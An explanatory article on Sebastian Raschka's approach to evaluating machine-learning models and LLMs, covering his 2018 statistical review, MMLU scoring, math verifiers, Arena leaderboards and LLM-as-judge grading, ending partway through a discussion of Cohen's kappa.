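# Sebastian Raschka on evaluating large language models

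## Raschka's 2018 paper and the basics of testing a model

Sebastian Raschka is a machine-learning researcher and author who has written since 2016 about how to test models and how far to trust the results. He was a professor in the Department of Statistics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, joined the New York start-up Lightning AI in 2022, and began working for himself about three years later. He now calls himself an "LLM Research Engineer". Most of his readers know him from his books, which include *Build a Large Language Model (From Scratch)* and its sequel, *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*. He also writes a newsletter, Ahead of AI, which he says in *About the Ahead of AI Magazine* reaches more than 150,000 researchers and practitioners.

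A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to answer questions and write. A base model has had only this training, while a reasoning model is trained further to write out steps before it answers. Testers often compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A common score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A model learns from the examples in its training set. Developers keep a separate test set out of training so they can see how the model does on new data.

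Raschka worked out his views on testing with much smaller programs in mind, mainly classifiers, which sort each example into one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam. In 2016 he began a series of four blog posts titled *Model evaluation, model selection, and algorithm selection in machine learning*. He combined them into a single paper of the same title in November 2018 (Raschka, 2018) and revised it in November 2020. The paper is a review. Other people invented nearly all of its methods, and Raschka contributed the ordering, the worked examples and the advice on when to use each method.

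### Three reasons to test

Raschka separates three purposes for testing. A developer with a finished model wants to know its generalization performance, meaning how well it will do on data it has not seen. A developer who is still tuning wants to find the best of many versions of one model. The versions differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. A researcher may want to know which learning algorithm suits a kind of problem, regardless of the particular model it produces from one training set.

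Choosing between models requires less accurate estimates than reporting how well one performs. Suppose three models would score 75%, 70% and 65% on a sound test, but a flaw in the test lowers every score by 10 points. The order stays the same, so a developer who only wants the best model can still pick it, but reporting its accuracy as 65% would understate it by 10 points. Raschka concludes that biased estimates are fine for choosing between models "if the bias affects all models equally", and he counts the absolute performance of a model among the hardest things to estimate in machine learning.

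### Estimating the accuracy of one model

The simplest procedure is the holdout method. The tester splits the data at random, typically two thirds for training and one third for testing, trains the model on the larger part, and counts its correct answers on the rest. Testing on the training data would give a score that is far too high, because a model that had only memorized its examples would score very well.

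The holdout method is less reliable on small datasets. Raschka illustrates this with the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. One random split put 38, 28 and 34 flowers of the three species into the training set and 12, 22 and 16 into the test set, so the species that was rarest in training was the most common in testing. Stratification, which means splitting each category separately in the same proportion, prevents this imbalance, but there is still a trade-off in how much data to hold back. Data held back for testing can't improve the model, so the score tends to be too low, but a smaller test set makes the score vary more. When Raschka repeated the Iris split 50 times, the average accuracy was 95% with half of the flowers held back and 96% with a tenth held back, but the individual scores varied more in the second case, where each test set had only 15 flowers.

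A confidence interval expresses how much a score might owe to the luck of the draw. The usual formula treats each answer as a coin toss that comes up "correct" with probability p. Over n questions the expected number of correct answers is np, and its standard deviation is √(np(1−p)). With 40 questions and a 50% success rate, that means 20 correct answers, give or take 3.16. Dividing by n turns counts into accuracy, and the 95% interval is then

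ACC ± 1.96 · √( ACC(1 − ACC) / n )

where ACC is the measured accuracy and 1.96 is the value from the normal distribution that belongs to 95%. An added example, not Raschka's, shows the size of the effect. A model that answers 30% of 270 questions correctly has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 270), or about 2.8 percentage points, and its interval runs from about 24.5% to 35.5%. Because n stands under a square root, halving that width would take four times as many questions, 1,080 in all.

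In the first of the 2016 posts, Raschka says he does not recommend this formula, and the paper advises repeating the split several times and averaging instead. The formula accounts only for chance in which examples landed in the test set. A different training set would also have produced a somewhat different model, and a single split does not measure that variation.

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, takes more of this into account. From a dataset of n examples, the tester draws n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others never. The tester trains a model on this sample, tests it on the examples that were never drawn, and repeats the procedure, usually 50 to 200 times. The tester can then use the middle 95% of the scores as an interval, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed.

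The chance that a given example never comes up in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.368. Each model therefore trains on only about 63.2% of the distinct examples, and its score is too low. Efron's correction, the .632 estimate, mixes two scores:

0.632 × (accuracy on the missed examples) + 0.368 × (accuracy on the training examples)

This estimate can be too high. Suppose a model memorizes its training data perfectly, and the labels are pure noise with two equally common values (again an added example). It scores 100% on the examples it trained on and 50% on those left out of training, so the formula gives 68%, although the model can do no better than 50% on new data. A later version, the .632+ bootstrap, replaces the fixed weight 0.632 with 0.632 / (1 − 0.368R), where R measures how badly the model overfits. With complete overfitting, R is 1, so the weight on the left-out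 examples rises to 1 and the estimate falls to 50%.

### Choosing a version without spoiling the test

A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test set to build the model. Raschka warns that the final score is then likely to be too optimistic, and uses the common phrase that the test set "leaks information". Each version's score is its true accuracy plus some luck, so choosing the highest score selects for good luck as well as good settings.

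Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the 270 questions above, all of them have a true accuracy of exactly 30%, and their errors are independent. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the best of the 20 will score about 35% on average, but on fresh questions that version would drop back to 30%. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which makes this gap smaller but does not eliminate it.

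The standard remedy is to split the data into three sets. The developer trains every version of the model on the training set, compares them on the validation set, and then uses the test set once, on the version that performed best. Raschka adds an optional last step of retraining that version on all the data before putting it to use, although no unused data then remain to test the result.

When there is too little data to split into three parts, developers can use k-fold cross-validation, which uses each example for both training and testing. The developer divides the training data into k equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. The score is the average of the k results. A larger k leaves more data for training in each round, so the score underestimates the model's performance less, but it requires more computing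 and tends to make the estimate less stable. Raschka follows Ron Kohavi's 1995 experiments, in which k = 10 gave the best compromise across several real datasets.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k to its maximum, the number of examples, so each round tests on a single one. Raschka supports its use on small datasets with a 2003 study by Douglas Hawkins and two colleagues. They fitted regression models to 100 examples at a time and compared the estimated quality of fit (R², on which 1 is perfect) with the true value. Leave-one-out estimates were off by 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149. With a holdout set of 10 examples, the average error was 0.123 and the standard deviation 0.504, which makes the estimate close to useless. A holdout set of 50 did nearly as well as leave-one-out.

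If a developer tries many settings with cross-validation and reports the best average score, that score has the same selection bias as one from a reused test set. Nested cross-validation addresses this with two loops. The outer loop sets aside part of the data, the inner loop chooses the settings by cross-validation on the rest, and the outer loop then tests those settings on the part set aside. In a 2006 study that Raschka cites, Sudhir Varma and Richard Simon found that the resulting performance estimate was almost unbiased.

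### Comparing two models, or two algorithms

When two models have different scores, the obvious check is whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Raschka advises against the common practice of comparing the two accuracies as though they came from separate samples. He cites 1998 simulations by Thomas Dietterich in which this test too often indicated a difference where none existed. The test also discards information, since both models answered the same questions.

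McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses that information. It ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong. Let B be the number of questions that only the first model answered correctly, and C the number that only the second did. If the models are equally good, B and C should be about the same, and the statistic

(B − C)² / (B + C)

should be small. A value above 3.84 would come up less than 5% of the time by chance.

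In Raschka's example, two models take a test of 10,000 items and score 99.7% and 99.6%, a gap of ten items. If they disagree on 12 items and split them 11 to 1, the statistic is 8.3 and the p-value is 0.0039. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the models were equally good. If they disagree on 40 items and split them 25 to 15, the gap is still ten items, but the statistic is 2.5 and the p-value is 0.1138, so the difference could easily be chance. The test that treats the scores as separate samples uses only the two overall scores, so its result is the same in both cases. Raschka does not calculate it, but it comes to 1.20, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level.

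The more common form of McNemar's test today has a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. Raschka gives the formula but doesn't apply it to his example. For the 25-to-15 split, it gives (10 − 1)² / 40 = 81/40, or about 2.03, which is even further below 3.84. Both versions are approximations, and for small counts like these he prefers an exact binomial test, which calculates the probability that 40 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15. That probability is about 15%, a figure that is also not in the paper.

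Comparing three or more models in pairs raises the chance that some pair will look different by luck. Raschka's procedure therefore begins with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to several models and checks whether they differ at all. The tester compares pairs only if this test finds a difference, and uses a stricter threshold for each pair. In his example, three classifiers get 84, 92 and 92 of 100 items right. Q is 7.53 and the p-value is 0.023, so the classifiers are not all equal.

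Raschka leaves the pairwise comparisons to the reader. The weakest classifier loses to the other two by 10 items to 2 and by 12 to 4, and McNemar's test without the continuity correction gives p-values of about 0.021 and 0.046. The Bonferroni method, which Raschka mentions, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, here three, and neither p-value is below the resulting 1.7%. The tester therefore knows that the classifiers differ but cannot say which ones do. Raschka acknowledges that such corrections reduce false alarms but miss more real differences, and he advises against relying too heavily on such tests.

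All of these tests compare finished models. To compare learning algorithms, a researcher has to train each one repeatedly on different data, as in Dietterich's 5x2 cross-validation. The researcher splits the data in half, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves, which yields two differences in accuracy. Five rounds yield ten differences. Dietterich's t-test divides the first difference by a measure of spread from all five rounds, so the result depends on which half came first. Ethem Alpaydin's F-test from 1999 uses all ten differences in the numerator, and Raschka recommends this version.

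### What he recommends, and what he assumes

Raschka ends the paper with a chart of his preferences, which comes to this:

| Task | Large dataset | Small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one model's performance | One training/test split, with the interval from the formula above | Repeated k-fold or leave-one-out cross-validation, with an interval from the .632 or .632+ bootstrap |
| Choose among versions | Training, validation and test sets | Repeated k-fold or leave-one-out cross-validation, plus a separate test set |
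| Compare models | McNemar's test; for several models, Cochran's Q first | (no separate advice) |
| Compare algorithms | Several independent training and test sets | The 5x2 F-test or nested cross-validation |

Raschka does accept the simple interval when the dataset is large, which might mean thousands or millions of records, because chance in how the data is split then matters less. He also warns that very large samples can make a trivial difference statistically significant, so a tester should ask whether the difference is big enough to matter.

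Most of the methods in the small-data column are impractical for large language models because they require training the model repeatedly, and a single training run is already very expensive. The confidence interval and McNemar's test still work, since they need only a finished model and its answers. Raschka recommends McNemar's test for when the developer can train only once.

Both tools rest on assumptions that were reasonable for classifiers in 2018. The formulas require examples that are independent and come from the same source as the data the model will be used on. A benchmark with ten questions about each passage of text violates independence, so its true interval is likely to be wider than the one the formula gives. Raschka also assumes that the tester knows what was in the training data, because in every procedure the paper describes, the tester makes the split. Someone who downloads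 a finished language model did not make the split and often cannot check for contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the training text. Unlike Raschka's uniform 10-point error, contamination can raise one model's score without changing another's, which makes even their ranking unreliable.

The paper also assumes that the task has one clear metric. Every example has a single true label, and an answer either matches it or does not. Raschka chose accuracy to keep the discussion simple, and noted in 2016 that other uses may call for other measures. When a language model writes an essay or a computer program, there may be no single correct text. In *Common approaches to model evaluation*, an appendix to a later book published by Manning, Raschka lists four common methods for evaluating such models: multiple-choice questions, verifiers that check answers programmatically, leaderboards,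 and other language models acting as judges.

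## Multiple-choice tests and answer verifiers

Raschka set out these four methods on 5 October 2025 in a newsletter article, *Understanding the 4 Main Approaches to LLM Evaluation (From Scratch)*. He had planned the material for *Build a Reasoning Model (From Scratch)*, decided it fell a little outside the book's scope, and later put it in the appendix. The article is his answer to people he advises, who often ask how to choose between models and interpret published results. "From scratch" means he builds most of the methods in short Python programs, so readers can see how a score is produced.

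Raschka sorts the methods into two groups. Multiple-choice questions and verifiers are benchmark-based, which means a program compares each answer with a stored correct one and the score is the accuracy. Leaderboards and LLM judges are judgment-based, so a person or another model decides which answer is better or how good an answer is.

Raschka tests Qwen3 0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it, and it needs only about 1.5 GB of memory. It comes in a base version and a reasoning version, so the two can be compared on each test.

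### How MMLU works

Raschka's example of a multiple-choice benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). It has about 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from high-school mathematics to biology.

One of the mathematics questions asks how many ways there are to put 4 distinguishable balls into 2 indistinguishable boxes. The options are 7, 11, 16 and 8. If the boxes had labels, each ball could go into either one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 arrangements. Without labels, swapping the boxes changes nothing, so the 16 arrangements form 8 identical pairs, and the answer is option D. A direct count also gives 8, with one way to put all the balls together, four ways to separate one ball from the rest, and three ways to split them two and two.

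The prompt consists of the question, the four options labelled A to D on separate lines, and the word "Answer:" followed by a space, which encourages the model to continue with a single letter. Some testers put five solved questions first (5-shot MMLU), but Raschka considers this unnecessary for current models. His program lets the model write up to eight tokens (words or pieces of words), reads them character by character, and takes the first A, B, C or D as the answer.

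The appendix published by Manning shows that the base version of Qwen3 0.6B chose option C, 16. That would be the right count if the boxes were labelled, but the letter alone doesn't show whether the model treated them as labelled or just guessed.

### Three ways to score the same answer

Taking the first letter is easy to understand but fragile. Raschka's function capitalizes each character before checking it, so if a model writes "The answer is D", the first match is the "a" in "answer" and the program records an A.

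Log-probability scoring avoids this by not asking the model to write anything. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token that could come next, and the tester can read off the probabilities of the four letters directly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model assigns these probabilities after the word "Answer:" in the question about the boxes:

| Next token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
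|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| C | 0.14 | −1.97 |
| A | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| B | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| All others together | 0.20 | |

A program that always writes the most probable token would begin with "The", and the letter it eventually extracts might not be the one the model rated most probable. Log-probability scoring compares only the four letters and picks D, the correct answer. Taking logarithms doesn't change how the letters rank. Programs use them because multiplying many small probabilities produces numbers too small to handle, while their logarithms can be added.

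Another variant, known as teacher forcing, feeds the model each complete option, such as "D. 8", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four strings. It takes about four times as long as log-probability scoring. *MMLU Benchmarking*, a guide in Raschka's public code repository, describes it as the most reliable of the three methods and better suited to reasoning models.

The guide reports results for all three methods on MMLU's 270 high-school mathematics questions:

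| Scoring method | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| First letter written | 58 correct (21.5%) | 57 correct (21.1%) |
| Most probable letter | 93 correct (34.4%) | 57 correct (21.1%) |
| Most probable full option | 86 correct (31.9%) | 78 correct (28.9%) |

Random guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Both models score slightly lower than that by the first method, and Raschka concludes in the article that neither is very good. But the base model does better than chance by the second method. Only six of the 10,000 random guessers he simulated scored 34% or more, so the base model's score almost certainly reflects some knowledge about these questions that the first method did not detect.

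The reasoning model probably scored 57 twice because both methods recorded an A for every question, a simpler explanation that Raschka does not mention. Exactly 57 of the 270 questions have A as their correct answer, and the two runs also had identical scores after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 questions. A reasoning model usually starts by writing out its thoughts, and if it opens with a word like "Okay", the letter-matching function finds an "a". Log-probability scoring has a related problem because a model about to write out its thoughts assigns a low probability to all four letters, so their order may mean little. If this explanation is right, 21.1% is the share of questions with the answer A and does not measure the model's mathematical ability.

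Larger tests of small models support this. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) describes a competition on evaluating models early in their training. It covers models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, for which MMLU's standard multiple-choice format gave no meaningful signal. A version in which the model completes a text gave a clearer signal. A published MMLU score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method, especially for a small model.

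### What an MMLU score is worth

Raschka values multiple-choice tests as quick, cheap and standardized diagnostics. He thinks a low score can reveal gaps in knowledge, but a high score does not show that a model is good in practical use, because people don't normally use models to choose from a list. The tests measure mostly recall. He also sees a use for them in checking how much knowledge reasoning models have lost through their extra training. His own results call for some caution about low scores, too. The base model seems to know nothing about high-school mathematics when its answers are scored by letter matching, but the low score is at least partly due to that scoring method.

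Another weakness, which Raschka does not mention, is that some of MMLU's stored answers are wrong. In June 2024, *Are We Done with MMLU?* presented MMLU-Redux, a subset of the questions that people checked by hand, against the original source where they could find it. The paper estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer key or a question with no correct option. Attempts to fix the errors automatically did not work well, even when the error types were already labelled.

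At that rate, about 1,040 of the 16,000 questions are faulty. If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of them, it would score about 93.5%. These errors hardly matter for a model that scores 34%, but as models approached the top of the scale, a difference of a point or two could reflect mistakes in the test as easily as differences in knowledge.

### How a verifier works

A verifier puts no limits on what the model writes and checks only the result. Raschka builds one for mathematics in *Evaluating reasoning models*, the third chapter of his book. One of his problems is to find a² + b² given that a + b = 3 and ab = 13/6. Since a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab, the answer is 9 − 13/3, or 14/3.

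The program first extracts the final answer from the model's text. The prompt includes an instruction to put this answer in a box, using a command from LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. The program takes the answer from the last box in the text. If there is no box, it takes the last number, and if there is no number either, it takes the whole text.

The program then removes differences in notation, a step called normalization. It deletes spacing commands, dollar signs and degree symbols, and rewrites fractions, roots and powers in the style of a calculator. For example, the LaTeX code for the fraction 14/3 becomes (14)/(3).

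The program then compares the result with the stored answer. If the two texts are identical, the answer is correct. Otherwise the program passes both to SymPy, a free Python library for algebra, which subtracts one from the other and simplifies. If the difference is zero, the answers are equal. Without this step, the verifier would reject many correct answers. The table shows what happens when the stored answer is 14/3 (the last two rows are added examples that follow from Raschka's code):

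| Model's answer | Same text as "14/3"? | Result with SymPy |
|---|---|---|
| 14/3 | Yes | Correct |
| (14)/(3) | No | Correct |
| 28/6 | No | Correct |
| 4 2/3 | No | Correct |
| 4.67 | No | Wrong |

Rejecting 4.67 is a choice, since it is only a rounded value, and Raschka's tests likewise treat 0.3333333333 as different from 1/3. Other rejections are errors. His first version of the comparison treated (14/3, 2/3) and (14/3, 4/6) as different, so he added code to split answers with several parts and check each part. Even the finished verifier rejects a correct −1 if the model writes the minus sign as a typographic character instead of an ordinary hyphen. Raschka points this out and gives a one-line fix in *Exercise solutions*, another appendix to the book. The two characters look the same on the page, so an error like this is easy to miss without inspecting the rejected answers.

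### Results on MATH-500

Raschka applies the verifier to MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems from a larger collection called MATH. *Exercise solutions* shows how the scores change as the test grows:

| Problems | Base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| First 50 | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| First 100 | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| All 500 | 15.3% | 48.2% |

The reasoning model is about three times as accurate as the base model on the full set, but it scored no higher on MMLU by any of the three methods. It also writes an average of 1,361 tokens per problem, compared with 97 for the base model. On an H100, a data-center chip, the full test took 185 minutes for the reasoning model and 13 for the base model.

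Raschka notes that the first ten problems are not representative. The confidence interval from his 2018 paper, which is unreliable for so few questions, would put the base model's accuracy anywhere from 2% to 58%. But chance does not easily explain the later fall from 27% to 15.3%. If the base model solved 27 of the first 100 problems and about 76 in total, it solved only about 12% of the other 400. If the problems are in random order, as Raschka says, a difference this large should occur less than once in a thousand tries. Harder problems toward the end or a change in how he ran the test could explain the drop, but he does not discuss it.

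The results also vary between runs and machines. The chapter reports that the reasoning model scored 50.8% on all 500 problems, while *Inference-Time Scaling via Self-Refinement*, another guide in his repository, reports 48.2% for the reasoning model and 15.2% for the base model. On the first ten problems, the reasoning model scored 90% on two kinds of processor and 80% on a third.

The wording of the prompt makes a much bigger difference. Given the problem about a² + b² with no further instructions, the base model worked through the steps and reached 14/3. When told to box the answer, it replied with only a boxed 10, which is wrong. In *Exercise solutions*, Raschka changes "question" to "problem" in the prompt, which raises the base model's score on the full set from 15.3% to 31.2% and the reasoning model's from 48.2% to 50.0%. The chapter describes a similar change as a gain of about 20%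 for the base model and a loss of 30% for the reasoning model, so the exact effect is uncertain. Raschka suspects that the base model had seen MATH-500 problems in this format during training.

To check whether the models had memorized the test, Raschka tried them on 50 new problems in the same style. The base model solved 36% and the reasoning model 80%, no worse than on the first 50 problems of MATH-500. He concludes that there is no sign of extensive overfitting. But the new problems may be easier, which would hide some loss of accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

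Using more computing to answer each problem also raises scores. For example, the model can answer a problem several times, and the program then takes the most common answer. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, says that the methods in the book's two chapters on this approach raise the base model's score from about 15% to around 52%. That is slightly above the reasoning model's score, with no further training. A MATH-500 score therefore depends on the prompt and the amount of computing as well as the model, and two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same prompt and amount of computing.

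### From test to training signal

Developers also use verifiers to train reasoning models. In the method that Raschka teaches, the model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the program compares each score with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct, it receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answer more probable, because its score is above the average, and the other three less probable. According to Manning's summary of the chapter on this method, the training improves the model's accuracy on MATH-500.

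Nobody has to grade the answers by hand, and a program can generate unlimited new mathematics problems. But training also passes the verifier's flaws on to the model. If the model writes a correct −1 with a minus character the verifier doesn't accept, it gets no reward and learns to avoid that answer. Rewards can teach format as well as mathematics. In one of the book's exercises, a correct answer without a box earns only half a point.

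### What a verifier misses

Raschka prefers direct checks whenever a task has a verifiable result, because they require few resources and are reproducible. Such tasks include mathematics and coding, where a tester can run the code against a set of tests. His book leaves out coding because running code written by a model requires a secure, isolated environment. Most essays, summaries and advice have no comparable check. He also warns that a good verifier can be tricky to build and that the test may partly measure the external tool.

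Most verifiers also check only the final answer. In an added example, a model asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and write 1/4. The method is wrong but the answer is right, so the verifier gives it full marks. If the same check were used as a reward, it would encourage the model to repeat the method. Scoring the steps requires another tool, such as a process reward model, which is a separate model trained to judge them.

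## Leaderboards and language models as judges

Raschka's two judgment-based methods can evaluate essays and advice, which a verifier can't check. A leaderboard, as he uses the term, ranks models by many votes, each choosing between two answers. An LLM judge grades each answer against a written rubric.

### From votes to Elo ratings

Raschka's example of a leaderboard is LM Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for the better one. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the site's founders, the site shows the models' names only after the vote, to keep a famous name from swaying the voter. Visitors write their own prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions for a model to memorize.

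A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Raschka therefore turns votes into a ranking with the Elo system, which was developed for chess. Every model starts with a rating of 1000. For each vote, his program first calculates how likely the winner was to win, given the two ratings R:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_loser − R_winner) / 400))

The winner then gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same amount. K sets how strongly a single vote counts, and Raschka uses 32. A surprising result therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one:

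| Winner's rating before the vote | Expected chance of winning (E) | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 200 above the loser's | 76% | 7.7 |
| Equal to the loser's | 50% | 16 |
| 200 below the loser's | 24% | 24.3 |

The order of the votes matters because each update starts from the ratings produced by earlier votes. Suppose models A and B each beat the other once, and A wins first. A rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. B now has a 45.4% expected chance of winning, so it gains 17.5 points when it wins the second vote. B finishes about 3 points ahead, at 1001.5 to A's 998.5, although each model won once. Raschka thinks the effect is usually mild, and suggests shuffling the votes, running the program several times and averaging the ratings.

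### Fitting all the votes at once

LM Arena avoids the problem with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It uses the same curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The difference is that a program looks for the one set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes together as probable as possible. In the example with A and B, the probability of one win each is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is A's chance of winning. This is largest when p is one half, so both models get the same rating. The order of the votes doesn't affect the result because their probabilities are multiplied together.

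Raschka says LM Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry ratings "recently", but *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, which then ran the site, announced the change in December 2023, citing more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. An Elo rating with a fixed K never settles. If K is 32, a vote between two equally rated models moves each rating by 16 points, whether it is the tenth vote or the millionth. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes this as both a benefit and a drawback of updating after each vote. The rating can follow a change in the data, but a joint fit to all the votes settles on the true value if there is one.

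A joint fit also lets the program calculate a confidence interval, which shows how far a rating could move before the votes became implausible. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open ranking code, gives an example using votes released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points (interval 1118 to 1131). An earlier preview of the same model had 1098 (1082 to 1114), and xAI's Grok 4 had 1093 (1078 to 1108). First place is secure, but second and third could easily be reversed. By the formula above, the 26-point lead means that voters would prefer the top model to the runner-up only about 54% of the time.

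The rating model can also compare two language models that voters never compared directly. If A beats B in three votes out of four, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. If B also beats C in three votes out of four, the gap between A and C is about 382 points, and A should beat C nine times out of ten. This added example assumes that voters rank all three models on a single scale. The prediction fails if C is very good at the prompts where A is weak.

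### What the votes measure

Raschka warns that the mix of voters, their choice of prompts and their biases all affect a leaderboard. Voters may choose a wrong answer because they like its style. The mix of voters also changes over time, which can make the ratings less stable. Developers can't use a leaderboard for quick feedback on a new version, because people need time to vote.

In the comments under the article, a reader with a background in statistics asks why these methods ignore differences between people. Raschka agrees that this is a good point and gives the example of em-dashes. ChatGPT's heavy use of them annoys people in tech circles, but he supposes that the people who rated its answers during training liked them. An average can hide such disagreement. If half of all voters always prefer model A and the other half always prefer model B, the two models get equal ratings even though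 no voter considers them equal.

LM Arena tries to correct for some of these problems. Its ranking code can add terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the fit attributes part of a model's success to how its answers look. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in one new kind of vote, people favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Since May 2026 the fit has included a term for each of these biases. Since September 2025 the site has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary, but none of these corrections measure whether the preferred answer was correct.

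### The dispute over private testing

Raschka also says that developers can game leaderboards. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed about 2 million LM Arena votes on 243 models. It found that LM Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on LM Arena.

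Choosing the best of many noisy scores selects for luck, just as it does when a developer reuses a test set. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. They also simulated the advantage of choosing the best score, but the results are hard to use because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, although more versions should produce a larger gain.

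LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these findings. It says the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real advantage is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. It also says that a policy published in March 2024 lets any company test as many versions as the site has capacity for.

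A company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise, so the overlap doesn't remove the problem. A rough calculation, which comes from neither side, suggests the size of the benefit. After 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. If the site kept those votes and added 2,000 new ones, the excess would shrink to about 7 points. LM Arena is right that fresh votes gradually remove the advantage, but a ranking published on the day of release can be off by several places.

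Real versions are not identical, so testing many of them also finds the one that voters truly like best. LM Arena thinks a good benchmark should do this. Singh and colleagues think it teaches companies to please this particular crowd. They trained a model on data with different shares of LM Arena conversations. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. LM Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an LLM judge, so human votes might not show the same gain. Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the LM Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

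At least one model was clearly built to appeal to voters. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LM Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every private result and limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time. Under the site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. But the site now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

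### Grading with a language model

An LLM can judge answers without a crowd of voters. Raschka uses gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, which runs on a computer with about 13 GB of free memory. His program sends it a prompt with four parts: a grading rubric, the instruction given to the tested model, a reference answer, and the answer to grade. On the rubric's five-point scale, 1 means the answer is irrelevant, wrong or far too wordy, 3 means it is incomplete or partly correct, and 5 means it is accurate, clear and concise.

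In Raschka's example, the instruction is to say whether a penguin can fly, given that all birds can fly and a penguin is a bird. The reference answer is yes, according to the premise. The answer to grade, which Raschka wrote himself, makes the same point in different words. The judge gives it a 5, with the explanation that it applies the premises correctly. A program that looked for identical text would have rejected it. Without the reference answer, a judge might mark "yes" as wrong because real penguins can't fly.

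The rubric combines several qualities in one number. A correct but very long answer deserves a high score for accuracy and a 1 for wordiness, so its overall score depends on how the judge weighs the two. Two judges could rate each quality the same and still give the answer different overall scores.

Raschka also used this judge to compare the base and reasoning versions of Qwen3 0.6B on the first ten problems of MATH-500. The comparison shows how to run a judge, but ten problems are too few to measure the models. Raising one answer's score from 1 to 5 raises the average by 0.4 points, and the verifier's scores on these ten problems were far above its scores on the full set.

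Raschka thinks judges work well partly because "evaluating an answer is often easier than generating one". This is clearly true of some tasks. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A reference answer makes judging easier still. Without one, a judge may need as much knowledge to find a mistake in a legal argument as a model needs to write the argument correctly.

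Judges are of limited use on the newest models. A tester can have people grade some of the answers and use their grades to correct the judge's bias. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half.

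### How well judges agree with people

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 judges, including the one Raschka uses. Three people and each judge compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked them as wrong, partly right or right. The study from the chip company Nvidia measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

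If two graders agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Correlation alone is not enough, since a judge that always scores half a point too low can still correlate perfectly with the human graders.

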